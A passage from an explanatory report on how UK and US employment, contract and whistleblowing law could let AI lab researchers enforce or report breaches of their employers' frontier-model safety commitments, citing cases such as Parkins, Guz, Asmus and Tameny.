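Her chances would be much better before the release than after it. English courts have long been willing to enforce a clear promise not to do something, often without weighing the inconvenience. Once the model is on sale, she would be asking the court to order the company to undo the release. The judge would then weigh the harm to the company against the benefit to her, and the crew in *Malone* lost on that comparison at trial. The judge should also give some weight to the public's safety, but she would need evidence of how much danger the missing filter creates.

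The order must also be clear enough to obey. The Court of Appeal thought the injunction against Tesco was too uncertain, but the UK Supreme Court disagreed because Tesco could tell what it had to do. An order not to release a model without a particular filter would be clear enough, but an order to keep risks "acceptable" probably would not.

A trial takes months to arrange, so the researcher would need an interim injunction to stop the model's release before the trial. At that stage she would have to show only that there was a serious question to try, not prove her whole case, and the judge would consider which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. But she would normally have to promise to compensate the company for losses from the delay if it won at trial. If, hypothetically, the delay cost £5 million a week and the trial was ten weeks away, she could owe £50 million. A court can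 waive or limit that promise, but she could not count on it.

The company could also dismiss her, and its promise to her would normally end with her contract. She could argue, following *Tesco*, that it could not dismiss her to get rid of a safety promise. Her argument would be weaker than the Tesco workers', because nobody had persuaded her to move by telling her that the promise was permanent. In *Reda v Flag* (2002), the Privy Council let a company dismiss employees without cause even though this stopped them from qualifying for share options. The judges in *Tesco* distinguished that decision but did not reject it.

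The new statutory limits on fire and rehire would not cover a safety promise in an employee's contract. mind HR's *Great Britain* reports that the government has postponed these limits again, to March 2027. Employees would be better protected if many of them had the same clause in their contracts, because the company would then gain little by dismissing one of them.

### Employment tribunals and the ordinary courts

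If the researcher still works for the company, she has to go to the ordinary courts, in practice probably the High Court, for an injunction, a declaration or damages for breach of contract. Employment tribunals are cheaper and less formal, but they cannot order a company to hold back a model.

Employment tribunals mainly hear claims created by statute, such as unfair dismissal, unlawful deductions from wages and retaliation for whistleblowing. They can hear a claim for breach of contract only if it arises from the end of the job or is outstanding when the job ends, and they can award no more than £25,000 for it. In *Ms L Wilson v Northern Life Care Limited trading as UBU* (2019), a former employee claimed wrongful dismissal, which means dismissal in breach of contract. The tribunal had to decide whether she had broken the employer's alcohol policy and confidentiality instruction, and whether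 any breach was serious enough to justify dismissing her, and it rejected her claim.

If the company cut the researcher's pay for refusing to help with the release, she could go to a tribunal without leaving her job, as Anderson and his colleagues did over their shift allowance. A right to refuse work without losing pay is therefore easier to enforce than a promise about the release itself.

### Refusing to help with the release

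Employees must obey lawful and reasonable instructions. The researcher could argue that an instruction to prepare the model for release was neither, because the company had promised her not to release it. The promise limits what the company may do, but it does not necessarily entitle her to refuse every task connected with the release. An express right to refuse would make her argument much stronger.

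The researcher could lose her job even if she were right about the contract. In Farrant v Woodroffe School (1998), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that an employer can fairly dismiss someone for refusing an instruction it had no contractual right to give, provided it reasonably believed it had the right. She might then win her notice pay but lose her unfair dismissal claim.

Even without a safety term in her contract, the researcher may have a right to refuse if the danger is close enough. The Employment Rights Act 1996, the main UK statute on individual employment rights, protects employees who take appropriate steps to protect themselves or others from a danger they reasonably believe to be serious and imminent. In Masiak v City Restaurants (1999), a chef refused to cook chicken that he thought was unfit to eat. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the Act covers steps to protect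 members of the public. The researcher could compare herself to the chef, but she would have more trouble showing that the danger was imminent, because a person using the model might take months to build a weapon, while bad chicken can make someone ill the same evening.

### Resigning

If an employer breaks the contract seriously enough, an employee who resigns because of the breach, without waiting too long, is treated in law as having been dismissed. This is known as constructive dismissal. The law firm Wrigleys (2018) describes a case in which the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a significant pay cut can justify such a resignation even if the employer has good reasons for the cut. By the same reasoning, a developer that broke an express safety term could not defend itself just by saying that a competitor was about to release a similar model.

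Breaking the commitment would still have to be a serious breach of the employee's particular contract. Pay is central to almost any job. A promise about a safety filter might be central for someone hired to test the company's safeguards, but probably not for someone in sales.

An employee who resigned and won her claim could expect her notice pay and, if she had worked there long enough, compensation for unfair dismissal. But she would have given up a well-paid job, and the model would still be on sale.

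An employee could also gain freedom from the contract's restrictions on where she may work next. Under General Billposting v Atkinson (1909), these usually no longer bind her if she leaves because of the employer's serious breach. Press reports in 2025 described non-compete clauses of up to a year at Google DeepMind. If breaking a safety promise freed a whole research team to join a rival at once, the company would have a much stronger reason to keep the promise than the prospect of nominal damages. The team would still have to protect the company's secrets, and later judges have questioned how far the rule extends.

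### The duty of trust and confidence

The researcher could also rely on the implied duty of trust and confidence, though the teacher in *Hamilton* did so without success. The leading decision is *Malik v Bank of Credit and Commerce International*. The bank collapsed in 1991 after a huge fraud, and two former employees who had taken no part in it said nobody would hire them because of where they had worked.

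The House of Lords decided the case in 1997 on the assumption that the bank had run a dishonest and corrupt business. It held that an employer must not, without reasonable and proper cause, behave in a way likely to destroy or seriously damage the trust between it and its staff. Running a corrupt business broke that duty even though the bank had not directed its conduct at these employees, and they could claim any financial loss that resulted. In later test cases, however, former employees failed to show that they had lost work because of the bank's reputation.

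*Malik* could help the researcher even if her contract had no safety term, provided the company had lied, for example by telling customers that the filter was working. If she had put her name to the model's safety report, the lie might damage her career. But *Malik* would help her much less if the company had openly decided to release the model without a filter. The company would argue that it had weighed the risks and had reasonable and proper cause, which would be no defence if it had broken an express term.

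The duty also binds employees. The judge in *Mbubaegbu v Homerton University Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* held that an employer can dismiss someone for a series of acts that together amount to gross misconduct, even if none is serious enough alone (Taylor Wessing, 2018). A developer could try to use this reasoning to dismiss a researcher who had copied files and sent angry messages.

### Reporting a broken contract

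Whistleblowing law could protect the researcher if she reported the release, but it would not stop the release. Section 43B of the Employment Rights Act lists the wrongdoing that a protected disclosure may concern, including criminal offences, failures to comply with a legal obligation, miscarriages of justice, dangers to anyone's health or safety, environmental damage and the deliberate concealment of any of these. The government's *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers factsheet* explains that sexual harassment was added to the list in April 2026.

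Breaking a published safety framework is not on the list, but if the framework is part of an employment contract, breaking it may be a failure to comply with a legal obligation. This follows from the Employment Appeal Tribunal's decision in *Parkins v Sodexho Ltd* (2001).

Parkins started work for Sodexho in January 2000. He complained that he had to use a floor-buffing machine in the evenings without a supervisor on site, and said that this broke both his contract and health and safety law. Sodexho dismissed him that April. He had not worked there long enough to claim ordinary unfair dismissal, so he claimed that the company had dismissed him for whistleblowing.

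The first tribunal thought that a complaint about his own contract could not count. The Employment Appeal Tribunal disagreed, seeing "no real basis" for treating contractual obligations differently from other legal obligations. It did not decide whether Sodexho had dismissed him for complaining, and sent the case back for another hearing.

The decision meant that almost any grievance about a contract could become a whistleblowing claim. In 2013 Parliament responded by requiring the worker to reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. During the debates, someone proposed excluding contractual obligations owed only to the worker. The minister, Norman Lamb, opposed this because a breach of a worker's own contract "might have wider public interest implications". Breach of a safety term would be a good example.

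In *Chesterton Global Ltd & Anor v Nurmohamed & Anor* (2017), the Court of Appeal explained how the new test works. Nurmohamed ran the Mayfair office of a London estate agency. He told his superiors that the company was misstating £2 million to £3 million in its internal accounts, reducing commission for him and about 100 other senior managers. The company argued that this was a private dispute about pay, however many people it affected.

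Lord Justice Underhill thought that a large number of affected colleagues would rarely be enough on its own, but he refused to rule it out. Tribunals should consider all the circumstances, and he thought four factors could be useful:

- how many people's interests the disclosure served
- what those interests were and how badly the wrongdoing affected them
- whether the wrongdoing was deliberate
- who the alleged wrongdoer was

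Nurmohamed won partly because he had alleged deliberate misstatements by a prominent business. The researcher's case would be easier because she would be reporting that a well-known company had knowingly left out a safeguard against mass killing, which few tribunals would consider a private matter.

The judges also discussed a report that a hospital was making its doctors work excessive hours. Such a report would concern the doctors' own contracts, but it would also be in the public interest because tired doctors endanger patients. Safety testers could make a similar argument if the company cut the time they had to examine a model.

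### What a safety term would add

Without a safety term, the company could argue that it had only departed from its own policy. In *Dr A Pober vs Money And Pensions Service*, an employment tribunal quoted an earlier appeal ruling that conduct may be "in breach of guidance without being in breach of a legal obligation". A worker who reports only such conduct does not satisfy the legal-obligation part of section 43B.

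Another appeal decision was more generous to the employee. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Law Cases* describes the claim of Mr Ogunlami, a healthcare assistant who reported that his supervisor was taking patients' food. He said this broke company policy but did not mention any law. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held in 2019 that this was enough, because an employee who breaks company policy will typically also be breaking their employment contract. Mr Ogunlami kept the £7,500 the first tribunal had awarded him for injury to his feelings.

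His case would help a researcher who reported that a colleague had switched off the filter against orders. It would help less if the chief executive had decided to release the model without the filter, since nobody would then be disobeying the company. A safety term would cover that decision because it would legally bind the company itself.

The researcher could be protected as a whistleblower if she reasonably believed that her contract included the safety framework, even if a court later ruled that it did not. Whistleblowing law protects a worker whose reasonable belief turns out to be wrong. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), the Court of Appeal protected a man who had reported what he thought was a crime, although no such offence existed at the time. The arguments from *Keeley* and the other handbook cases may therefore protect the researcher even if they are too weak to win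 a claim for breach of contract. She would need to have held her belief when she made the report, so mentioning her contract in it would help.

### What staff can already report

Safety researchers can already report much of what worries them as a danger to health or safety. The Act refers to the safety of "any individual", so it covers the public as well as the company's staff. A researcher who reasonably believed that a model would help people make biological weapons could report that danger without mentioning a contract or a framework.

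The Act requires a danger that has occurred, is occurring or is "likely" to occur. In Kraus v Penna (2003), the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted "likely" in the same list to mean probable, not merely possible. If the researcher thinks there is a 1% chance that the model will help someone kill thousands of people, she cannot say that the deaths are probable. She could argue that the release endangers people now, as a speeding driver does even if nobody crashes. That reading seems reasonable, but she would not need it if the commitment were a contract term, because she would only have to report that the company had promised a filter and had not installed one.

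Foreign law may also fill part of the gap, because section 43B covers legal obligations under any country's law. If Google broke a framework that California's SB 53 requires it to follow, a DeepMind researcher in London could report this as a breach of a legal obligation, whatever her contract said. A safety term would therefore add most where a company's promise goes beyond its statutory duties, or where it skips a procedure without creating an obvious danger.

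The protection also depends on whom she tells. The government's guidance *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons* says workers must use the proper channels, such as their employer or a "prescribed person", meaning a regulator or other body on an official list. Telling her employer is the simplest option, but it isn't very useful if the employer made the decision. The law protects disclosures to journalists only under stricter conditions. She would usually have to show, for instance, that she had already reported the matter or had good reason to fear retaliation, and that going to the press was reasonable.

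Britain has no regulator dedicated to frontier AI. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, does not appear to be on the list. It relies on companies' voluntary cooperation (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026, summarising a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute). Adding a body to the list is fairly simple. The private security regulator joined in June 2026 through a short piece of secondary legislation (Security Industry Authority, *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place*, 2026).

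### Proof, money and time

The law forbids retaliation for a protected disclosure, but the researcher would have to show that she was treated badly because of her report. The first tribunal in *Parkins* thought the employee's manager had dismissed him because of a row between them. The appeal judges sent that question back, but expected employees to find it hard to prove the real reason for a dismissal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a recent American example, in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections, and she disputes the reason it gave.

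In *Chesterton*, the Court of Appeal listed three advantages of whistleblowing claims over ordinary claims for unfair dismissal: they are available from the first day of a job, compensation is uncapped, and the employee can ask for interim relief. The Employment Rights Act 2025 will reduce the first two advantages by shortening the qualifying period for ordinary claims from two years to six months and removing the cap on compensation for them.

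Interim relief can require the employer to keep paying full wages until the hearing, as Personnel Today explains, but the employee has to apply within seven days of losing the job. Parkins waited almost three months for a decision on his application, and the appeal judges said the delay had largely defeated the purpose of interim relief.

LawAI points out that a non-disclosure agreement can still be a powerful deterrent to making a protected disclosure, even when a court might refuse to enforce it. In early November Google DeepMind was easing its lifetime ban on criticism for new recruits only, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). An employee who wants to sue or make a disclosure also needs evidence, and copying confidential documents may give the company a reason to dismiss her.

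In the High Court, the losing side normally pays most of the winner's legal costs, which could run to hundreds of thousands of pounds. A judge may treat an employee who wins only nominal damages as the loser. Tribunals are much less risky because each side usually pays its own costs. A union could cover the expense if its members were willing.

Shares may matter more to an employee than legal fees. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit terms in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Unvested shares, which an employee receives only by staying, are easier to lose. If the London researcher was due £400,000 in shares over the next two years (an invented figure) and the company dismissed her with proper notice, a contract claim would probably recover little of that. She would do better with a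 whistleblowing claim because a tribunal can compensate her for lost shares, but she would still have to prove why the company dismissed her.

The government is considering changes to the whistleblowing system. In *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework*, Harris, Morris and colleagues summarise their review for the government and describe "a complex and challenging landscape". Hill Dickinson's *Whistleblowing government backed research questions effectiveness of current whistleblowing framework* (2025) reports that faster processes would help whistleblowers feel safe. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026) invites views on reform until 8 January 2027. Hodge (2026) reports in *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports* that the number of whistleblowing reports from workers bringing tribunal claims has risen sharply. Experts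 disagree about whether this reflects better reporting channels, worse management or AI tools that make complaints quicker to write. More claims are likely to mean longer waits.

Courts can move faster than tribunals, but perhaps not fast enough to stop a release. In *Malone*, the High Court refused an interim injunction on 5 November 2009 but ordered a speedy trial. It gave judgment on 19 February 2010, more than three months later. A frontier developer could release a model and start work on its successor in that time. A late injunction could still force the company to withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, or to add the filter. But if the company has published the weights, people will have copied them, and a court order could not recover every copy.

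## Whether employees in the United States have an equivalent route

Most of the people who build frontier models probably work in the United States, where UK contract law won't help them. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Google in nearby Mountain View. The blogger Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that in late July 2026 Anthropic had 5,567 employees and OpenAI had more employees than Google DeepMind. The companies do not appear to publish a breakdown by country, but estimates of DeepMind's London staff range from about 1,000 to 1,200.

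Employees can usually rely on the employment law of the place where they work, even if their contract names another. For example, a British court will respect a clause choosing Californian law, but the clause cannot remove basic protections employees have under the law of the country where they normally work. Similarly, under section 925 of California's Labor Code, an employer cannot make people who live and work in the state give up California law as a condition of the job, unless their own lawyer helped to negotiate the clause. So engineers doing the same work for the same company normally have to argue from California law if they work in San Francisco and from English law if they work in London.

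### At-will employment and company policies

Employment is at-will by default in every state except Montana, so either side may end the job at any time without giving a reason. Statutes forbid firing people for some reasons, such as race, but most American employees have no equivalent to Britain's general right not to be unfairly dismissed. An employee who won an argument about a safety commitment could be fired soon afterwards, unless a statute protected them.

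The employer and employee can agree otherwise, and American courts sometimes find such an agreement in a policy that the employer wrote alone. Under the Restatement of Employment Law, a summary of the case law that the American Law Institute published in 2015, a policy statement that an employer makes available to its staff is binding if it can reasonably be read as limiting the employer's power to dismiss them. The employer can change or withdraw the statement for the future by giving reasonable notice, but cannot take away rights that employees have already earned.

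Unlike a promise about when the company may release a model, a promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers fits this rule well, because it limits the employer's power to dismiss people.

The California Supreme Court's *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc.* (2000) shows how the rule works. John Guz joined the engineering company Bechtel in 1971. In 1993 he lost his job after the company closed his six-person unit and gave its work to another office. He argued that Bechtel could dismiss him only for good cause, citing his long service, good reviews and the company's written policies.

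The court held that long service and pay rises did not create a contractual right to keep the job. A senior manager's evidence that Bechtel dismissed people only for good reason did not establish one either, since nothing showed that employees knew of this practice. The court treated the written policies differently, because when an employer distributes formal policies to its staff, a court may infer that it meant them to rely on those policies and that they did. Employees accept the employer's offer by continuing to work, so they don't need a bridging clause.

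Bechtel also had guidelines on how to choose people for layoffs, which are the closest thing in the case to a safety framework. The word "guidelines" counted against Guz, as did the fact that Bechtel had distributed them mainly to supervisors. But they were long, formal and detailed, Guz's manager had been told to follow them, and employees had seen the company use them. The court thought a jury could treat them as part of the contract. A researcher who runs tests for dangerous capabilities could describe a developer's internal testing procedures in much the same way.

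Guz still lost his main argument, because Bechtel's policies did not limit its freedom to close a unit. A developer would argue that releasing a model is the same kind of business decision. The court did not decide whether Bechtel had broken its own rules when it chose Guz for dismissal, or what remedy he could have if it had.

He also relied on the duty of good faith that California law implies into every contract. The court held that this duty protects what the parties agreed but cannot add new obligations. The British duty of trust and confidence protects employees slightly more, because an employer can break it without breaking any other term, as the bank did in *Malik*.

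California courts have enforced policies on matters other than dismissal, including demotion and severance pay. But the court explained in an earlier case that in each of these examples "an employer promises to confer a significant benefit on the employee". A promise to test a model before release would not easily fit that description, for much the same reason it would probably fail the British aptness test.

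### Disclaimers and the power to end a policy

Many American employee handbooks state that they are not contracts. Bechtel's policy stated that employees had no agreements "guaranteeing continuous service". The California Supreme Court held that a court must consider such a disclaimer, but that it is not decisive when other parts of the employer's documents contain detailed promises.

An at-will agreement that the employee has signed is harder to overcome. The law firm Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) notes that the court in *Guz* collected several cases in which an implied understanding could not override such an agreement. In *Dore v. Arnold Worldwide*, an advertising agency's offer letter stated that the job was at will, meaning that the agency could end it "at any time". The employee argued that these words did not rule out a need for good cause, but the California Supreme Court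 disagreed. A letter like this deals only with dismissal, so it would not by itself cancel a separate promise about safety. But if it also stated that it contained the whole agreement, an employee could hardly argue that a safety framework was also part of the contract.

New York gives disclaimers more weight. In Lobosco v New York Telephone (2001), an in-house lawyer claimed that his employer had dismissed him for reporting misconduct, even though its code of conduct promised that nobody would suffer for doing so. The state's highest court rejected his contract claim because the code also stated that it was not a contract. A developer could use a similar disclaimer to avoid being contractually bound by even a promise not to retaliate, though whistleblowing statutes might still protect the employee.

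An employer can also end the policy. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that it would find them other management jobs if it eliminated theirs. It said it would keep this policy "so long as" no change materially affected its ability to carry out its business plan. In October 1991 it announced that the policy would end the following April. Sixty former managers sued, but 52 of them had signed away their claims.

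In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court ruled four to three against the eight remaining managers. It held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite length after a reasonable time if it gives reasonable notice and does not touch vested benefits such as pensions. The court found that the managers had accepted the change by continuing to work. The policy had still been worth something, because Pacific Bell had to follow it while it was in force.

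The dissenting judges thought Pacific Bell had promised to keep the policy until a particular condition was met. The company had told its managers that the condition was not meant as an "easy out", and it did not try to prove in court that the condition had been met. The majority answered that the condition was too vague to measure.

Even if Anthropic's commitment to pause had been a term of its Californian employees' contracts, the company could probably still have dropped it in February 2026 under *Asmus*. The policy had been in place for more than two years, but the notice might have been a problem, since Pacific Bell gave its managers about six months' notice and Anthropic's policy only requires the company to publish a new version by the date that version takes effect. An employee could still sue over a breach that happened before the change.

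A safety commitment is much easier to abandon under *Asmus* than in Britain, where an employer needs the employee's agreement or a clear contractual power to make such a change. A promise tied to a definite event, such as an outside laboratory's approval of a particular model, might survive longer. The rule also varies between states. Arizona's highest court held in 1999 that an employer cannot change a contractual handbook policy unless employees agree and receive something in return beyond keeping their jobs.

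### Promises made to recruits

A recruit who gave up something because of a developer's promise can try promissory estoppel. Under this doctrine, an American court may enforce a clear promise if the company should have expected someone to rely on it, the person did rely on it, and injustice would otherwise result. English law normally allows promissory estoppel only as a defence, so American employees are better off on this point.

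In Toscano v Greene Music (2004), a manager resigned from his job after another music company promised him one, and that company then withdrew its offer. A California appeal court held that he could claim the wages he would have earned in his old job, even though both jobs were at will. He had been promised a job and had lost one, whereas a researcher who joined a developer because of its public safety framework would have to show that the framework contained a clear promise on which a recruit could reasonably rely, despite its warnings that it might change.

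A fraud claim fits better if the company never meant to keep its promise. Andrew Lazar was running a family restaurant-equipment business in New York when Rykoff-Sexton, a Los Angeles company, recruited him. According to his complaint, Rykoff told him that it was financially strong and that his job would be secure, when it had recently performed very badly and was planning a merger that would eliminate the job. When he asked for a written contract, the company told him that its word was its bond. He moved his family to California in 1990 and lost the job two years later.

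In *Lazar v Superior Court* (1996), the California Supreme Court allowed an employee to sue his employer for fraud. A company that makes a promise it does not intend to keep is lying about its intentions. The employee must also show that the company intended them to rely on the promise, that they reasonably did, and that they suffered a loss as a result. At-will employment does not defeat the claim, because the company committed the fraud before the job began. The employee may also be able to win punitive damages, which are not available for an ordinary breach of contract.

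Suppose a developer promises a safety researcher that her team will get a fifth of its computing power, while allotting the team only a twentieth in its internal budget (invented figures). The budget would be strong evidence that the company never meant to keep its promise. Without a document like that, she would struggle to prove fraud, because a broken promise is not enough by itself. A developer that sincerely promised to be careful but changed its mind when a rival got ahead has not defrauded anyone, and this is probably the more common situation.

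She would also have to prove a loss. Lazar had given up a secure job, but a researcher who doubled her salary by joining the developer might have lost nothing that a court could measure. Moving costs, or shares she forfeited by leaving her previous employer, would be easier to claim. If she had moved to California for the job, section 970 of the Labor Code might also help. It forbids employers to use knowingly false statements about the kind of work on offer to persuade people to move, and the employee can claim double damages.

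### Wal-Mart's code of conduct

*Doe v Wal-Mart* (2009) shows how cautiously an American court may read a corporate code that protects people outside the company. Wal-Mart's contracts with its suppliers set standards for pay, working hours and child labour. Workers at factories in China, Bangladesh and three other countries said that their employers had broken these standards and that Wal-Mart had failed to monitor the employers properly. They claimed that Wal-Mart had promised the suppliers that it would carry out inspections for the workers' benefit.

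The code stated that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures", such as factory inspections, to monitor the standards. The federal appeals court for the western states nevertheless held that Wal-Mart had only reserved a right to inspect and had not promised its suppliers that it would, so the workers had no promise to enforce.

A developer's employees have a contract with the company itself, so they start in a better position than the factory workers. But a developer could use the same reasoning to argue that a sentence about how it will monitor risks describes its own powers and plans. The unions behind the Bangladesh Accord avoided this problem by having the brands make their promises directly to the unions.

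### What an American union could win

A union that persuaded a developer to sign a safety agreement would be in a stronger legal position in the United States than in Britain. Under section 301 of the Labor Management Relations Act 1947, a union can sue an employer in federal court for breaking a collective agreement, even if the agreement doesn't state that it is legally enforceable. The agreement also applies directly to the employees it covers, so nobody has to show that its terms became part of their individual contracts. In practice, most agreements send disputes to an arbitrator, and the union usually decides which ones to pursue.

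Getting the company to sign is harder. The National Labor Relations Act requires an employer to bargain with a recognised union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". That requirement is broader than the British list of pay, hours and holidays, but it does not cover everything that affects staff.

In *First National Maintenance Corp. v NLRB* (1981), a cleaning company ended its contract with a Brooklyn nursing home in a dispute over fees and dismissed the employees who worked there. The US Supreme Court held that the company did not have to bargain with their union about the decision, only about its effects on the staff. The court listed "product type and design" among the decisions that affect employment too indirectly to require bargaining. Deciding to release a model looks very much like one of these decisions. A union would do better to demand enough time and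 staff for testing, or protection from discipline for employees who refuse to approve unfinished tests.

The company could still choose to bargain about releases. The union could not lawfully hold up the whole agreement to get a promise on that subject, but if the company made one, the union could sue to enforce it.

The union might not be able to represent many senior researchers. The Act excludes supervisors, who use independent judgment to hire, discipline or direct others. The courts also exclude managerial employees, who help set the employer's policies. In *NLRB v Yeshiva University* (1980), the US Supreme Court put a university's professors in this category because they effectively decided what it taught and whom it admitted. A developer might argue that researchers who help decide whether a model is safe to release are managerial too, so giving researchers more say over safety could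 weaken their right to unionize.

Silicon Valley's white-collar workers have mostly stayed out of unions, as KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* observes. The timing isn't ideal for unionizing either, because the National Labor Relations Board, which runs union elections, has a Republican majority and may reconsider several precedents now that it has enough members to decide cases again. OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* (2026) describes student workers who withdrew their petition while a decision protecting student unions was at risk.

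### A safety union or a pledge to resign together

In a recent online proposal, a writer considered whether American AI researchers should form a union for safety. The writer complained that developers had repeatedly used safety commitments to attract researchers and then abandoned those commitments. A researcher might warn her manager that she will leave if this happens, but her resignation alone would change little. A union could let many researchers threaten to resign together.

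The author then raised several objections. Business strategy falls outside compulsory bargaining, and team leaders would probably count as supervisors. Many researchers need their jobs to keep their visas, and many hold valuable shares that they would lose by leaving. A company can also permanently replace employees who strike over pay or conditions, but not those who strike over its violations of labour law.

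Matt Bruenig, a labour lawyer, largely disagreed with this pessimism, and his reply persuaded the author that a union was possible. Others pointed out that union contracts can protect members from dismissal without good cause, help with immigration problems and protect unvested shares. They also noted that leading a team does not automatically make someone a supervisor. These points are good answers to the worries about personal risk, but weaker answers to the objection that a company need not bargain over its products.

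The author instead suggested a public agreement to resign if a developer crossed specified red lines. A third party could tell the company how many people had signed while keeping their names confidential, and could decide whether the company had crossed a line. The red lines would be difficult to write. People would not give up millions of dollars over a minor lapse, but by the time a company did something bad enough, it might be too late for resignations to matter. A company could also look for ways to follow the wording while defeating its purpose.

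*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, addresses the separate problem that researchers who stop work alone may only help a rival. Signatories would stop advancing AI capabilities for a set number of months, but only if enough people at every frontier developer had signed. They could take leave or work on safety instead of resigning.

At-will employees can normally resign without breaking a contract, but the company can also dismiss them for threatening to leave, unless federal labour law protects them. That law covers employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union. In 1962 the US Supreme Court protected seven machinists who had walked out of a freezing workshop. But in 1953 it had let a television station dismiss technicians for handing out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes and didn't mention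 their labour dispute. Researchers who protested against a model's release only because of the danger to the public could likewise be left unprotected, so they would be wise to explain how the release affected their own work.

It is also unclear how many researchers would sign. Zvi reports that by late July, 546 people at Anthropic, or 9.8% of its staff, had signed an open letter about being able to slow frontier development, but signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job. *Unions for AI safety?* also suggests that many researchers may want faster development than their managers do, because they enjoy the work or own shares.

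Researchers already have some influence without a formal pledge. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the best-paid researchers have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that companies struggle to replace them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Staff say they helped move the company towards supporting regulation, though OpenAI attributes its positions to what it sees in its own technology. OpenAI dismissed three employees at the start of October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and Curi took this as a sign that the company's tolerance for dissent was limited.

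### Arbitration, secrecy and OpenAI's exit terms

American employment contracts often require employees to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. In *Epic Systems v Lewis* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that employers can also use these clauses to stop employees from suing as a group. A claim about a safety commitment would lose much of its value in arbitration, because there would be no public judgment for governments, customers or other employees to rely on. Employees have sometimes pressured employers into dropping these clauses. Google stopped requiring its employees to arbitrate in 2019, after thousands walked out over its handling of sexual harassment.

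A developer that says its policies are not a contract may have trouble enforcing the parts that benefit it. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023) cites a 2012 decision in which a California court refused to enforce an arbitration clause in a handbook because the handbook stated that it was not meant to create a contract.

OpenAI's former exit terms show how much pressure a company can apply through contracts. Departing employees had to agree to stay silent or give up shares they had already earned. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that employees had apparently faced this choice since 2017, and that those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Few outsiders knew about the terms until May 2024, when Kokotajlo wrote that he had refused to sign and had given up shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

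Within days of press coverage, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not. It also released them from the ban on criticism, except for those whom the company had also promised not to criticize. AIWI cites one estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. Anthropic had similar terms in some severance agreements. That July, it said it had been removing them and would not enforce the old ones.

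These changes did not alter the law, so another developer could still propose similar terms. If OpenAI later tried to enforce the agreement against a former employee who had spoken out in reliance on the company's message, the employee could invoke promissory estoppel. Ordinary confidentiality duties also remain, and Kokotajlo was still bound by those he took on when he joined. Federal law lets employees disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not let them publish them.

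A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would prevent companies from using secrecy agreements or compulsory arbitration against people who report AI dangers. Until it passes, they have to rely on state laws and older federal ones.

### Dismissal for refusing to break the law

California employees may have a better claim that does not depend on a contract term. In *Tameny v Atlantic Richfield* (1980), an oil company's employee said it had dismissed him for refusing to help fix petrol prices. The California Supreme Court let him sue for wrongful dismissal, although he had no contractual right to keep his job, because an employer cannot use the threat of dismissal to make employees break the law.

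*Green v Ralee Engineering* (1998) is closer to a safety researcher's situation. Richard Green inspected parts for an aircraft supplier and alleged that it fired him for complaining internally that it was shipping defective parts. The court allowed his claim because federal aviation rules expressed an important public policy on safety.

A researcher dismissed for refusing to help release a model in breach of her employer's safety framework could now make a similar argument, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. Ben Gantt, a student at Harvard Law School, thinks an employee dismissed for disclosing a serious AI risk might win a claim of this kind. He still wants stronger whistleblowing laws, because employees need to know before they speak that the company cannot dismiss them for it. No court appears to have decided whether the duty in SB 53 is important enough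 to support the claim.

This is probably the strongest route currently open to an American employee. She would not have to show that the framework was part of her contract, or that the company had lied when it hired her. An at-will clause would not defeat the claim. She could also seek damages for distress and sometimes punitive damages, which she could not get for breach of contract. But the claim would only compensate her for losing her job, and the company could still release the model. The company could also rewrite its framework before the next release, as SB 53 allows. A collective agreement could prevent such a rewrite while it was in force, but no frontier developer appears to have signed one with its American researchers.
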